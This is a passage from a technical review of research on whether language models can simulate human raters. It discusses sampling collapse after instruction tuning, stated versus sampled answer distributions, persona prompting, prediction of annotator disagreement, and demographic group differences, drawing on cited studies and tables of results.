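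Newer models vary in how badly they collapse. Jang and colleagues repeated the test on five other instruction-tuned models. The averages below are from their published results and cover five targets. Chance alone would give a perfect sampler a score of about 0.04 with 200 calls.

| Model | Average distance from the target, separate calls |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 |
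| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 to all 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its total. This is clear progress, but an error of 0.29 could still turn a 60/40 split into 89/11.

### What instruction tuning does to sampling

Base models do better than instruction-tuned ones on the same kind of test. In three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average distance was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base versions. For the instruction-tuned versions, it was 0.34 for Llama 3.1, 0.45 for Mistral and 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Mistral's developers say they tuned it without RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause of the larger distances.

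The error grew at each stage after pretraining in OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage of training. The base model's distance was 0.236. It rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and to 0.411 after direct preference optimization, which trains it to favor preferred replies over rejected ones. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, raised it to 0.442. Further training doesn't always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 with continued pretraining, mostly on code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

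The base models received three worked examples in their prompt and the tuned models received none, which could have made the base models' task easier. To address this, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the weight changes from instruction tuning to the base model. Qwen2.5's distance rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125% of it.

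They suggest that the training objective is responsible. If a developer rewards one reply at a time, a model scores highest by always giving the reply with the highest expected reward, and varying its answers only lowers its score. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't isolate the objective's effect. Each OLMo 2 stage builds on the one before, so the figures don't show what any stage would do by itself, and nobody has run the comparison on matched pairs of much larger models.

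### Sampled ratings and stated distributions on surveys

The same collapse appears on real survey questions. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and had GPT-4o answer each one under 100 profiles, which specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. They then paired 20 of the questions with five of the profiles and repeated the call 50 times for each pair. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of these 100 pairs, and gave the same answer more than 90% of the time in 80 of them.

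The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results, even though 100 profiles that each give a fixed answer could still add up to the right distribution. Asking the model once to state the distribution, without any profiles, reduced the distance to 0.22. Copying the profiles of people who had actually answered each question gave 0.48, so badly chosen profiles were not the problem.

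Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had already found this gap with older models. Their questions covered US politics and society, international opinion, and people's interest in reading particular books. They compared three ways of getting a group's distribution of answers from a model: asking it to state the distribution, asking it for 30 simulated answers in one reply, and reading the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. If a developer made the same call many times, the proportions of each answer would approach those probabilities.

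| Method | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated distribution | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 | – | 0.495 |

Giving every option an equal share gave a distance of 0.363, so GPT-4's own probabilities were worse than a guess that ignores the question. They still held useful information, because flattening them mathematically reduced the distance to 0.273, though the same treatment helped Llama little. The 30-answer strings are also at a disadvantage, since even 30 draws from the true distribution differ from it by 0.115 on average.

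A distance near 0.22 isn't especially good either. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess the same distributions for two of the three sets of questions. The workers' average distance was 0.250, and GPT-4's was 0.204. The researchers note that few people would trust a survey made of guesses about what others think.

The advantage of stated distributions extends beyond opinion polls. On nine tasks in *BehaviorBench* (2026), a behavioral science benchmark, most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated it than when they sampled from it. Models trained specifically on records of human behavior were the exception. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones, so language models can learn to sample well with suitable training.

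The survey results may overstate how well stated distributions would work for a developer who wants ratings of chatbot responses. Pew publishes its results, and a model may have read them, or reports about them, during training. No published poll covers a newly written chatbot response. Jang and colleagues partly address this by looking at the 25 questions on which GPT-4o's stated distributions were worst. Stating still beat sampling on those questions, 0.34 to 0.49. But these were Pew questions too, and they acknowledge that nobody can check a stated distribution for a new population without asking some of its members.

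### Giving everyone the most likely answer

Simulated pools can also lose variety when each rater is assigned their most likely answer, a problem that isn't specific to language models. Suppose two groups of equal size prefer response 1 at rates of 0.7 and 0.55, and the simulation uses only each rater's group. Predicting response 1 for every rater is correct for 62.5% of them, while drawing each rater's answer at random from their group's distribution would be correct for only about 54%. The more accurate method therefore produces a unanimous pool, although the real raters split 62.5 to 37.5.

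If every simulated rater instead gets the average answer for their profile, only the variance between groups (V_group) remains. This removes the variation within each profile (V_self and V_person), which is usually the larger part of the total. Using the most likely answer instead of the average also removes all variation within profiles, but its effect on total variance is less predictable, as a second pair of groups shows.

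| Rates in the two groups | Human variance | Variance if everyone gets the most likely answer | Variance if everyone gets the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.55 | 0.234 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.040 |

When the groups fall on opposite sides of 50%, the total variance is slightly too high, and a 40-point difference between the groups becomes a 100-point difference. So this method usually makes a pool too uniform, but it can exaggerate the division on questions that divide the profiles.

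Ordinary statistical predictors also show less variation than the people they simulate. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that, on a Taiwanese election survey, a regression produced 38% of the human standard deviation and a random forest 72%, compared with 67% to 85% for three language models.

The sampling failure pushes a developer toward this outcome even when accuracy on individuals isn't the goal, because a model that always returns its top option gives each profile the answer it rates most likely. The two problems need different remedies, because better sampling wouldn't help a developer who then selects the simulation that predicts individuals most accurately. That selection would again favor the most likely answer.

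### How much variation survives

The test on the newest model found that simulated respondents differed very little from one another. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, August 2026) simulated all 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals. GPT-5.4 received a profile of each person with 14 demographic facts and generated 30 simulated versions of them at a temperature of 1. The questions covered eight effects of immigration and asked how justifiable 19 kinds of behavior are, on a scale from 1 to 10.

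The simulated answers varied less than the human ones on all 27 questions. On average, their standard deviation was 24% of the human one when the model answered the questions in separate batches, and 23% when it answered them all at once. The reduction is larger in terms of variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The published figures for the 19 moral questions imply a ratio of simulated to human variance of about 0.15. On eight questions, including those about theft, bribery and whether immigration gives poor people a better living, all 60,360 simulated respondents gave the same answer.

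Some human variation on such questions may come from careless answers, which a simulation doesn't need to reproduce. But carelessness can't explain the rest of the pattern. On the death penalty, the human standard deviation was 2.99 and the simulated one was 0.64.

Homosexuality was the exception, with 70% of the human standard deviation preserved. Lam and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 treats it as Singapore's one live moral controversy. But Singaporeans' answers about the death penalty vary just as much, to two decimal places, and the model's answers varied far less on that question. Another possible explanation is that the profiles included religion and age, which may divide simulated opinion more sharply on homosexuality than on the death penalty. The simulated distribution for homosexuality was still wrong, because its average was 5.05 and the human average was 3.38.

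Richer profiles can bring the total variance much closer to the human level. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models 31 facts about each of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The facts included demographics and the person's own answers to 21 questions about values, such as how much they care about following rules or protecting nature. The models then answered 15 other questions from the survey, and the researchers measured how much of the variance in the answers a regression could predict from the profile. The figures below are fractions of the total human variance.

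| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable from the profile | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Gemini's simulated raters vary nearly as much overall as human raters do, with a ratio of variances of 0.87, but most of their variation is between profiles. Simulated people with the same profile hardly differ at all, whereas real people with the same profile differ a great deal. The models make up for some of this missing variation by exaggerating how much the profile matters. If they had given each profile its true human average, as far as a regression can estimate it, the ratio would have been about 0.19.

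Repeating the calls didn't restore the missing variation. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for 1,000 of the profiles, and the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profiles don't explain. They didn't repeat the test with Gemini, which they ran at a temperature of 0.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. On whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, variation from the profiles alone was 1.22 times the total human variance in both models. On interest in politics, the simulated answers barely varied. 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's said they were "quite interested", compared with 33% of real respondents. One in five real respondents said they were not at all interested, but only one in a thousand simulated respondents did. When a question lets respondents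 select several options, this lack of variation can leave some options with no simulated respondents at all, as *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found.

### Whether varied wording adds disagreement or noise

For developers who need a separate answer from each simulated rater, and so can't switch to stated distributions, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt between calls. Each call uses one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question, and one of three positions for the profile. With the same profiles and number of calls, this reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's results and Pew's from 0.46 to 0.36, or by 21%. On a subset of 13 questions, reordering the options alone produced more than half of the improvement, as did rephrasing the question alone. Changing only spaces, punctuation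 and the prompt's opening words produced 13% of it.

Nearly any added variation would help a pool that has collapsed onto one answer, so the reduction by itself doesn't show that the new variation resembles human disagreement. Jang and colleagues looked for signs that it does. Random noise should blur the difference between Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning profiles, but the two differed significantly on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27. The correlation between simulated and real party gaps also rose, from 0.57 to 0.68. In two small open models, the pooled answers moved toward the distribution that the same model gave when asked directly. For Qwen3-8B, they ended up closer to that distribution (a distance of 0.29) than to an even split among all the options (0.36).

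These results make pure noise unlikely, but they are modest. The party gap had the right direction on 19 of 25 questions (76%), up from 16 (64%), an improvement of only three questions.

They also don't show whether the variation is within raters or between them. Rewording a question changes the answer that the same profile gives from one call to the next, so it adds to V_self in the variance split described earlier but not to V_person, the lasting differences between people with the same profile. If a simulated rater picks the longer response in one call because the options were reordered, that doesn't make it more likely to pick longer responses in later calls. A realistic pool should include some of this inconsistency, because people are inconsistent too. Keeping one wording per rater would make the differences between raters stable, but they would reflect how a developer formatted the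 prompts rather than what the raters value.

The same limit applies to another workaround, asking the model to state a distribution of answers for each profile and then sampling from it with an ordinary random number generator. If the stated distributions are accurate, this could give every item the right spread. But the answers to each item are drawn separately, so a simulated rater has no lasting tastes beyond those in the profile. Either method could therefore supply soft labels, as a single stated distribution could, but not the data for individual scores.

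### Personas, temperature and mixed models

Personas add repeatable variation to simulated ratings. *Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2024) tested two 7-billion-parameter models by having them label 571 social media posts as toxic or not, 1,000 times with different personas and 1,000 times with none. Agreement with the human majority varied much more with personas than without them. When selected personas were rerun 30 times each, their ranking stayed almost exactly the same, so their effects were not random. However, this variation is in accuracy, so a persona that makes a model worse at recognizing toxic posts increases it without adding a viewpoint that any person holds.

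Even with personas, simulated annotators tend to agree with one another more than human annotators do. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, with descriptions of the people who had labeled two datasets. Six people had labeled tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35. The simulated annotators reached 0.81 at a temperature of 0 and 0.58 at 0.8. On abusive messages to chatbots, alpha was 0.65 for the human annotators, and 0.91 and 0.60 for the simulated ones at the same two temperatures.

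At the higher temperature, the simulated annotators of the chatbot messages disagreed slightly more than people did. But alpha can match the human value even when the simulated annotators disagree about different messages than people do. With GPT-4o, temperature had little effect. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 lowered the distance from Pew's results from 0.479 to 0.463 on the 13-question subset, about 15% of the reduction from varied wording.

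Base models collapse less, but their average distances from known distributions are still 0.19 to 0.24, enough that a 60/40 split could come out as 80/20.

Mixing models from different companies may add more variation than mixing personas. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to label transcripts of tutoring sessions. In a preliminary check, agreement depended more on which model did the labeling than on which expert persona it had, so they chose models from several providers. They wanted to find unclear labeling rules, and disagreement between models is useful for that whether or not it resembles disagreement between people.

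Models in a simulated pool can differ from one another only because they make different errors. On the European question of whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's average answer was 0.56 human standard deviations too low and GPT-5-mini's was 0.49 too high. In a pool drawn equally from the two, this gap alone would add variance equal to about 28% of the human total. The pool's average would be nearly correct, but neither model represents a group of people who hold its view. Both models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions, so mixing them would leave much of the error.

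## Which model outputs people will disagree about

A simulated pool can have the right amount of disagreement overall but have it on the wrong responses. Researchers test for this by checking whether a model's uncertainty, or the disagreement among several models, rises on the items that divide people. The link is weak for chatbot responses but stronger for some other texts, including hate speech and political documents. Many of the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, but three of the studies below include models from 2026.

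### Predicting the vote on five datasets

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict how annotators will vote. One of their five datasets, HelpSteer2, covers preferences about chatbot responses. The other four cover whether posts on the social network Gab are hate speech and whether Reddit comments express a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. They kept only items with at least four annotators, since one accidental click can make three annotators appear to disagree. From each dataset they drew 1,000 items at random and another 200 on which annotators strongly disagreed.

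The study compared pairs of models at five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. One model in each pair was an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which answered either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. The other was DeepSeek-R1 or a smaller model trained to imitate it. R1 learned to produce long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as math and coding. Each model either stated the share of annotators who would choose a label or answered ten times, in which case the share was how often it gave that label. The largest models only stated shares, because sampling from them cost too much. Every prompt included the annotation guidelines and told the model to consider why people might disagree.

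Stated shares tracked human variance better than sampled ones in 95% of 120 matched comparisons. On HelpSteer2, for example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with reasoning reached a correlation of 0.21 when it stated a share and 0.12 when its answers were sampled. But the comparison is unfair to sampled ratings, because the sampling prompt asked which label the majority would choose. A model that always predicted the majority label correctly would give the same answer all ten times and show no disagreement.

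The table gives the correlation between predicted and human variance on the random items. Each prompted model output a predicted vote share. DeBERTa is a much smaller language model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,250 to 2,000 items with human vote shares.

| Dataset | Best prompted model | DeBERTa, fine-tuned on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (chatbot responses) | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
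| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Human votes helped on every dataset except HelpSteer2. The best correlation on HelpSteer2, 0.23, came from DeepSeek-V3 after it wrote out its reasoning. This correlation accounts for about 5% of the differences in human variance between items.

Part of the shortfall comes from the small human panels, which would lower even a perfect prediction's score. Suppose the true share who prefer a response is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across items. Let v be the true variance of an item and s the variance of five observed votes, which averages 0.8v. A perfect prediction of v would then correlate with s at only

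r = 0.8 × Var(v) / (SD(v) × SD(s)) = 0.8 × 0.00556 / (0.0745 × 0.0998) ≈ 0.60.

The ceiling for HelpSteer2 may be even lower. Its extra raters normally judged only disputed items, so requiring four raters may have removed many items on which people agree, leaving less variation to predict. A correlation of 0.23 is therefore less bad than it looks, though still far below the ceiling in this example.

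Larger models also did better on HelpSteer2. Across the six combinations of reasoning and prompt, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from 0.65 to 0.91. Newer and stronger models may therefore do better too. When the prompt included five example items with their human vote shares, the models' own estimates were further from the HelpSteer2 votes in every matched comparison.

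### Why training on checkable answers hurt

On the sharply divided items, R1 and its imitators beat the matching instruction-tuned models in only 18% of comparisons. Instruction-tuned models came closer to the human shares in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned first, so reasoning itself did not cause the R1-type models' poor results. Making the R1-type models reason longer, by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", rarely changed the results significantly.

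Ni and colleagues looked for an explanation in 40 hate-speech posts on which R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines and treated them as if every annotator would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, one post called the left "desperate to win midterms". R1 did not count the left as a protected group, so the guidelines seemed to give a clear answer. V3's reasoning included the possibility that people on the left might find the post offensive.

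Training on math could produce this difference. A math problem has one right answer, and models are rewarded for settling on it. The same tendency would lead to lopsided predictions about votes, which are accurate when people agree and badly wrong when they don't. On random items, most of which divide people less, the R1-type models came closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons, which fits this account. The exception was HelpSteer2, where the R1-type models also did worse on random items.

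The explanation is tentative. Ni and colleagues chose the 40 posts because the two models disagreed about them, and none was a chatbot response. Four of the five R1-type models had learned by imitating R1's output rather than through their own reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

### A good score for guessing 50/50

On the 200 sharply divided HelpSteer2 items, the small fine-tuned models seem to do far better than the table suggests. ModernBERT, the other small model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned, missed the human share by 0.094 on average. The best prompted model missed it by 0.17 or 0.18, depending on which of the study's tables is correct. Ni and colleagues take results like this as evidence that human labels are valuable.

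But they had selected items with a minority share between a third and a half, so always answering 50% would miss by at most 1/2 − 1/3 ≈ 0.167. HelpSteer2 used no more than five raters per item, so the votes must have split 2–2 or 3–2, and the constant answer would miss by 0 or 0.10. ModernBERT's 0.094 is about what the constant answer would score.

ModernBERT may have been doing something very similar. If a model trained to minimize squared error can't predict which responses people prefer, it gets the lowest error by always outputting the average vote share. This would also explain why ModernBERT's predicted variance had almost no correlation with human variance on random items (0.003), and why its average error on those items was 0.27, compared with 0.23 for the best prompted model.

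On the divided items, each of the 30 combinations of prompted model, reasoning and prompt that stated a share did worse than a constant 50%. Their predictions must often have been too one-sided or have leaned toward the wrong answer. However, the models were not told that all 200 items were divisive, and a constant 50% would do badly on items where people agree. A fair test of whether a model can spot divisive responses therefore has to include responses people agree on as well as divisive ones.

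*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with average scores in emotion labeling. Four models labeled 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each, using any of 28 emotion categories. Qwen3-8B came closest to the human distributions, with an average divergence of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 for GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Inoshita and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower divergence to cautious labeling, including frequent use of "neutral", which avoids large errors. On a second dataset, where people rated sentences on scales such as unpleasant to pleasant, Qwen had the smallest average error but the weakest correlations with human ratings. Its predictions varied only about half as much as the human ratings.

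They also measured whether the models were most uncertain about the comments that divided people. For each comment they computed entropy, which is high when answers are spread evenly over many labels. The correlation between human and model entropy was 0.20 to 0.24 for all four models, and 0.47 for a small model fine-tuned on the same collection of comments. (Some of the 2,000 comments may have been in that model's training data, which would inflate its score.)

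Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model's answers closer to the human distributions. For three of the models, it also made uncertainty track human disagreement across comments more closely, with entropy correlations rising from 0.11–0.16 to 0.20–0.21. GPT-5.4 mini's correlation was already about 0.21 at temperature 0 and did not improve. No model exceeded about 0.22 at any single temperature.

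### Uncertainty in a judge's scores

Before a model writes a score for a response, it assigns a probability to each possible score. These probabilities may be concentrated on one score or spread over several, so they can show the model's uncertainty even when the prompt doesn't ask about disagreement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) checked whether the probabilities are more spread out on items people disagree about.

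On 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the correlation between GPT-4o's spread and the human judges' spread was 0.19 to 0.27. It was 0.24 even when GPT-4o scored the two responses separately, without seeing them side by side. On 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses, the correlation depended on what people were rating:

| Attribute | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
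| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Correctness may be highest because claims that are hard for people to check are also hard for a model to check. The zero for verbosity is a bad sign for a simulated pool, since differences in length are the most common apparent cause of divided preferences in HelpSteer2.

Wang and colleagues also tried HelpSteer2's direct preferences between two responses, which are closer to the data that reward models usually learn from, and found no correlation. Both models' choices depended heavily on which response came first, and uncertainty caused by the order of the responses is unrelated to people's opinions of them.

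When GPT-4o explained its judgment before giving it, its probabilities became more concentrated. On MT-Bench, the average standard deviation of its scores fell from 0.116 to 0.041 of the scale, and the correlation with human disagreement on direct comparisons fell from 0.27 to 0.19. This seems to conflict with Ni and colleagues, who found that writing out the reasoning helps instruction-tuned models. The results probably differ because Ni and colleagues asked how other people would vote, so the reasoning could consider both sides, while GPT-4o gave its own verdict, and reasoning toward a single verdict reduces the uncertainty in the final score.

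### Training a judge to predict the vote

Instead of reading disagreement from an ordinary judge, a developer can train one to predict it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, developed a way to do this with only one vote per pair of responses. The judge states a probability p that a rater will prefer response B. It then receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If the true share of raters who prefer B is q, the expected reward is

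1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The judge can change only the last term, which is zero when p = q, so over many pairs it scores highest by stating the true share. This scoring method suits ordinary preference data, which rarely include several votes on the same pair.

Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. Its mean squared error fell from 0.126 to 0.076, so its typical miss shrank from about 35 percentage points to 28. Training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each used the same number of votes but gave a larger error, 0.097. Rescaling the untrained model's answer probabilities by a single fitted number is much simpler, and it reduced the error to 0.084.

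The votes in this experiment came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered under randomly chosen personas, so Gemma learned to predict a simulated pool. Its error does not measure how well it would predict people. Li and colleagues ran one test on human labels, with three annotators per item, but scored only agreement with the majority. The trained Gemma agreed with the majority 73% of the time and GPT-4 66%. A judge could reach either score without being able to tell a 2–1 vote from a unanimous one.

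### When models disagree with one another

The most favorable evidence comes from comparing several models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated 14 text-classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a passage concerns fiscal policy. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labeled 100 texts per task. The three researchers independently labeled the same texts using the same instructions.

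Disagreement among the models was measured as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that applied the label, so it is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, the average was 0.075 on texts that the coders labeled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that split them. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. For most models, small changes to the prompt also affected the labels more on texts that split the coders. This gives some support to varying the prompt's wording between calls, since the added variation would tend to fall on contested items.

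The models' disagreement also predicted disagreement among people outside the research team. Nakamura and colleagues gave crowd workers the ten texts per task on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. On the same measure, disagreement among the workers was 0.14 higher for the texts on which the models agreed least.

These results may not carry over to preferences between chatbot responses, because much of the disagreement here seems to have come from unclear instructions. On one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha), and most of the recent models also agreed better with the coders. Clearer rules would be unlikely to have had this effect if the coders had disagreed because of their values. Ambiguous rules confuse both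 people and models, so the models disagree with each other about the same texts that people do. But thirteen models with similar training may all prefer thorough answers, and they would then agree about a long response that people disagree about.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 pairs of chatbot responses from PRISM and had about nine people in the United States rate each response from 1 to 100, either as text or as speech. GPT-4o also rated each response ten times. The further apart its average ratings of the two responses in a pair were, the more the human raters tended to agree with one another, with a rank correlation of 0.38 for text and 0.23 for speech. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash showed the same relationship.

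A single person's rating matched the full panel's choice of winner 76% to 78% of the time on the pairs with the widest gaps, and 49% to 52% of the time on those with the narrowest. Broukhim and colleagues sensibly suggest collecting fewer human ratings for pairs with a wide gap.

A narrow gap between a model's ratings of two responses is harder to interpret. The measure of human agreement is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters, so it rises whenever one response is clearly better. It is low both when nobody has strong feelings about two equally good recipes and when half the raters love one response and half love the other. A developer of a pluralistic reward model needs to find the pairs that divide raters, but the gap can't distinguish them from pairs that raters feel indifferent about.

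### Knowing that people will split, and how

Predicting that people will disagree about a response is easier than predicting how they will vote, because many causes of disagreement are visible in the text. A model can detect that a request is vague, or that one response is seven times as long as the other, without knowing anything about the raters. The vote also depends on who the raters are. When a user writes about a loss, a religious reply and a secular one are likely to divide people in many places, but the religious reply might get 70% of the votes in a devout town and 30% in a secular city.

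A model can also predict the variance well while getting the share of votes wrong. The formula p(1 − p) gives 0.21 for both of those votes, so a model that predicts the city's result for the town gets the variance exactly right but the share wrong by 40 points. Variance hardly changes near an even split, going from 0.25 at 50/50 to 0.24 at 60/40 and 0.21 at 70/30. A prediction of 70/30 for an evenly divided item misses the share by 20 points but still gives 84% of the correct variance.

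Models can disagree on the right texts but by the wrong amount. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the models' average disagreement on texts that split the coders was about the same as in an 11–2 vote. A 2–1 vote among the three coders scores 0.44 on the same measure, nearly twice as much. A developer who used the models' votes as soft labels would record a strong consensus on texts that had divided people.

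To measure how much a judge's probabilities reveal about the human distribution, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's full distribution with a simpler prediction that everyone would choose its most likely answer. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, using the full distribution reduced the earth mover's distance from the human ratings by 14%, from 0.218 to 0.188 of the scale. For direct comparisons on MT-Bench, it reduced the distance by 10%, from 0.226 to 0.203, but a single average value did better than the full distribution on a variant of the measure that penalizes large errors more heavily.

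## Whether demographic profiles reproduce group differences

Developers who simulate raters often give each one a demographic profile, hoping that the pool will then disagree along the same lines as the population. For this to work, four things have to be true:

- Groups of people rate the same output differently.
- The model has learned how their ratings differ.
- Naming a group in the prompt makes the model apply what it has learned.
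- Enough of the disagreement lies between groups to be worth simulating.

Most of the tests use offensive comments, hate speech, emails and tweets, and a few use chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Most of the models tested are open-weight and far smaller than today's leading models.

### Whose ratings a model matches without a profile

A model's ratings may already be closer to some groups' ratings than to others' before anyone adds a profile. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with opinion surveys and found that the models' opinions were closer to some groups' than to others'.

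Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, looked for the same thing in ratings of texts. They tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite workplace emails are, and how intimate tweets are. The human ratings came from 971 annotators, about six per text, on five-point scales. For each text, the researchers read off the probability that a model assigned to each answer letter and compared this distribution with the ratings from each demographic group. Their score turns earth mover's distance into a similarity:

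s = 1 − EMD / 4,

where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

Without a profile, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. This gap between White and Black annotators averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Across the three tasks combined, every model was closest to people with a college degree. The models were almost equally close to men and women.

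Part of the racial gap comes from the data. Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, and a model's spread-out prediction matches a single rating less well than it matches several. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group and text, the base models' gaps shrank considerably and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank but kept their direction in every model. However, which group a model matches best by default depends on the task. On offensiveness, the White–Black gap was only 0.023 for instruction-tuned models, and among education groups, 9 of the 12 models were closest to people with a high-school education or less.

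An early study of chatbot safety, *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), compared GPT-4's ratings with those of 112 raters from DICES-350. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the raters' average at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the typical individual rater. To test whether GPT-4 agreed more with some demographic groups than others, the researchers shuffled the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times and measured how well GPT-4 matched random groups of the same size. Its correlation with each of the ten race and gender groups was within the range expected by chance. But that range was wide, from 0.44 to 0.64 for Latinx women, so the sample was too small to show whether GPT-4 agreed more with any group.

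Pooling many questions can reveal differences that are too small to detect on a single question. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on what counts as reasonable in law. Clear demographic differences on single questions were rare, but across all questions and models, the models' alignment with people differed detectably between groups on all four demographic splits.

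In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) used offensiveness ratings from several world regions and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They collected the cases where a model chose a label that no person had given, summarized the model's uncertainty in those cases, and looked for the annotators whose own summaries were most similar. If region, age and gender made no difference, 25% of every group would be in the quarter of annotators most similar to the model. The figure was about 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and about 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

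These figures were nearly identical across all four models and three source datasets. Lai and colleagues attribute this consistency to a bias in the models' shared training data. But when they built the models' summaries from the same dataset the annotators had rated, the figure for young sub-Saharan African men ranged from 13% to 27% across models. The method of summarizing may therefore explain some of the consistency.

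### How far apart the groups are

Group differences in these datasets are real but mostly small. In the offensiveness data that Occhipinti and colleagues used, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the overall mean on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. Women rated comments 0.003 above the mean.

A small average difference between groups can hide larger differences between their subgroups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that ratings of chatbot safety did not clearly vary by race or gender alone when other traits were held constant. But women reported fewer safety risks than men among Asian raters, and more among White and South Asian raters. A profile that specifies only gender can't reproduce both patterns.

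Some disagreement about safety also comes from misreading the task rather than from differing values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modeled the labels of individual DICES-350 raters and found that some had judged the whole conversation when they should have judged only the chatbot's last reply. If such misreadings are more common in one group, the data will show a group difference that a developer wouldn't want to reproduce.

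### Whether models can predict the differences

The most direct test is to ask a model how two groups differ. Movva and colleagues described the DICES annotation process to GPT-4 and asked which of two racial groups had found a conversation less safe, comparing White raters with Black, Asian and Latinx raters in turn. All the correlations between GPT-4's answers and the real differences were close to zero.

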